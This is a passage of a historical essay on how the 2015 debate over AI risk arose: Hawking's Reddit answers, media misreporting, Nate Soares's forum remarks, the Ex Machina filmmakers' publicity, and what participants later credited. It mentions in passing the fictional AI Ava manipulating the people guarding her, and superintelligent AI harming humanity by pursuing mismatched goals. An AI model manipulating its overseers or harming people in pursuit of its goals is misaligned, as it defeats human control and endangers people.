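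Hawking had replied to the charge of scaremongering three months before the award. He agreed to answer questions on Reddit, which collected them from 27 July to 4 August 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* invited readers to ask about "Terminators, Cylons or other human-robot hybrids". (Cylons are the enemy machines in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.) Hawking selected words from a scrolling screen at about 15 a minute, and UPI (2015) reported on 8 October that he had spent weeks composing his replies in his free time. Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reproduced the exchange about AI on the Future of Life Institute's site on 12 October, after the answers first appeared.

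The best-known question came from a teacher of AI and robotics, who asked whether it was naive to dismiss the evil machines of the films. Every class ended up having "The Terminator Conversation", as the teacher called it, and the teacher used it to argue that the media exaggerate the danger. Real software, the teacher said, has no motives or evil morality. It relentlessly carries out a function that people wrote, and the danger is that it will do something unforeseen in an unusual case. The teacher added that the media often presented Hawking and Musk as believers in "evil AI", although the letter they had signed did not say that.

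"You're right: media often misrepresent what is actually said," Hawking wrote. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI will be very good at reaching its goals, and that people will be in trouble if those goals differ from their own. The 2014 essay had left out this step in the argument. His example was an anthill flooded for a hydroelectric project, which Tegmark reused two years later in *Life 3.0*.

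Hawking accepted most of what the teacher said. He blamed the media and didn't mention films. The two still differed over scale, since the teacher was describing ordinary faulty code, while Hawking applied the same reasoning to a machine that could outthink everybody. When someone else asked whether he meant current systems, he said that he was thinking of the future, and that nobody knew whether human-level AI would arrive within a lifetime.

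The exchange is also some evidence that an old film could be useful. The students all knew *The Terminator*, so they raised the subject of dangerous machines themselves, which they might not have done without it. The film had misled them about the danger, but their questions led to a lively lesson in which the teacher explained how software really fails.

The Independent covered Hawking's answer in much the way he had just complained about, under a headline that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". The story explained the anthill argument correctly and said that such machines might kill people by accident. But it also said that people see Hawking's ideas as "a belief in Terminator-style 'Evil AI'", a quotation that merged two of the teacher's phrases. The teacher had written that the media presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI", and had separately asked whether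 it was naive to discount the layperson's "Terminator-style" version of it.

Other writers attributed film plots to Hawking. A HuffPost contributor summed up the "Musk-Hawking view" as a machine that reflects on the pointlessness of biological intelligence and decides to exterminate us. That is close to Ultron's reasoning and has little in common with Hawking's example of a dam and an anthill. But the summary could as easily have come from *The Matrix*, and the writer names no film as its source.

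### People who thought films might help

The most direct question about one of the four films came on 11 June 2015, when Nate Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. He had just become head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. A participant asked what he thought of popular portrayals of AI risk, and whether spreading awareness did more harm than good. They gave *Ex Machina* as an example, saying it "doesn't really present the full AI arguement" but does make the risk obvious.

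This is a reasonable argument for the film. Someone who has watched Ava trick Caleb already understands that a machine could manipulate the people guarding it, which takes a page or two to explain in prose. Soares answered more than thirty questions that afternoon, but the thread has no reply to this one. He may have run out of time or not thought it pressing.

In his other answers, Soares said there had been "a huge wave of interest" in the year since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, and gave much of the credit to the Future of Life Institute and its conference. Until 2014, he said, people had regarded his field as "fairly kooky", and journals had turned down several of MIRI's papers because of their unusual motivation. He now expected less of that. He wasn't sure the interest would last, and could imagine looking back on it as "a nice fad". These answers concerned scientists and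 donors, whom a book and a private conference could reach more easily than a film.

Soares criticised Hollywood in passing for being too comforting. In films, he said, you can build something that looks cute and fluffy and it will magically acquire a spark of human curiosity. He thought that respect for truth, beauty and wonder would not come automatically with intelligence, and that engineers would find it very hard to put in. *Chappie*, which had opened three months earlier, is a fair example of what he meant, though he didn't name it. Etzioni complained that films make machines seem to want power, while Soares thought they make machines seem to want the things we do. A viewer could pick up both mistakes from the same film.

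Sinai and Synapses' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*, an article about Soares, recommends a different film image. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop, so the house floods. The broom has no malice and does exactly what Mickey told it to do, so it is closer to Hawking's anthill than anything in the four films.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the resemblance to fiction was an obstacle. The Georgia newsletter quotes him as saying in 2014 that some of what he had been discussing sounded "like science fiction or fantasy or romance", but that some of it would happen and more people should think about it seriously. The Hawking essay had made a similar appeal that spring.

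The people who made *Ex Machina* used its publicity partly to reassure the public about AI. In May 2015, as the film expanded to 2,000 American screens, Garland, Shanahan and the film's other consultant, Adam Rutherford, took questions on Reddit. *Alex Garland, Writer and Director of 'Ex Machina', Did an AMA* (Burgess, 2015) reports that many people wanted to know how close anybody was to building something like Ava, and that the answer was "not very". The University of Chicago's *Scientists discuss* reports that when scientists there discussed the film, they did not go as far as its character Nathan, who predicts that machines will one day look back on people as we look at fossils. They talked instead about automation, which the film hardly touches, and discussed an Oxford estimate that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk.

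### What people later said had started it

Participants gave different explanations for the burst of attention, both at the time and in later years.

| Who | When | What they thought had drawn the attention |
|---|---|---|
| University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Winter 2015 | Musk's remarks at MIT |
| Sofge, in Popular Science | January 2015 | Reporters who recycled Musk and Hawking |
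| Soares | June 2015 | Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference |
| Etzioni | 2016 | Bostrom's book |
| Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* | 2017 | The Hawking essay |

None of the five chose a film, although the essay Tegmark chose begins with one. Most of the campaigners and their critics credited something closely related to their own work or disputes. Tegmark had organised the essay, Soares's institute worked on the problem Bostrom described, and Etzioni was arguing with Bostrom in print. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Even they agreed with him about the cause, but they attributed the impact of Bostrom's book to its clear argument, which they thought he had failed to address.

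The record only partly supports crediting the book. It came out in the summer of 2014, after the Hawking essay and Musk's CNBC appearance, so it cannot have prompted either. It did prompt Musk's August tweet, and it probably did more than the television interviews to persuade scientists. People who learned about the subject from colleagues would naturally remember the book, while newspaper readers would remember Musk's remark about summoning a demon.

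Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018 that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that nobody had listened. This does not fit the record well, because the press had paid attention to little else he said about AI, as Sofge complained at the time. Musk presumably meant governments, which had not acted on his call for oversight. If so, no amount of news coverage from the warnings or the films would have counted as success to him.

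Later praise for the films has mostly been about their quality. Introducing an interview with Garland on his podcast in March 2020, Lex Fridman called *Ex Machina* one of the greatest films ever made about AI. When Fortune (2023) asked ten leading AI technologists to name the film with the most accurate, nuanced or prescient picture of AI, the top choice was *Her*, a love story that preceded all four films and in which the machines simply leave. Neither Fridman's introduction nor Fortune credits a film with starting the argument over risk.

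In 2025, ten years after the question about *Ex Machina*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. In the podcast episode *How Movies Can Better Prep Us for the AI Threat* (2025), Soares's host praised the short fables the two wrote to open the book's chapters, which illustrate how an AI might eliminate humanity as a side effect.

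Films did not bring Soares himself to the subject. He told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that he had seen *The Terminator* but was "never really a movie guy". He preferred Vernor Vinge's novels, and remembered that Vinge had attended one of the 2015 meetings on AI alignment.
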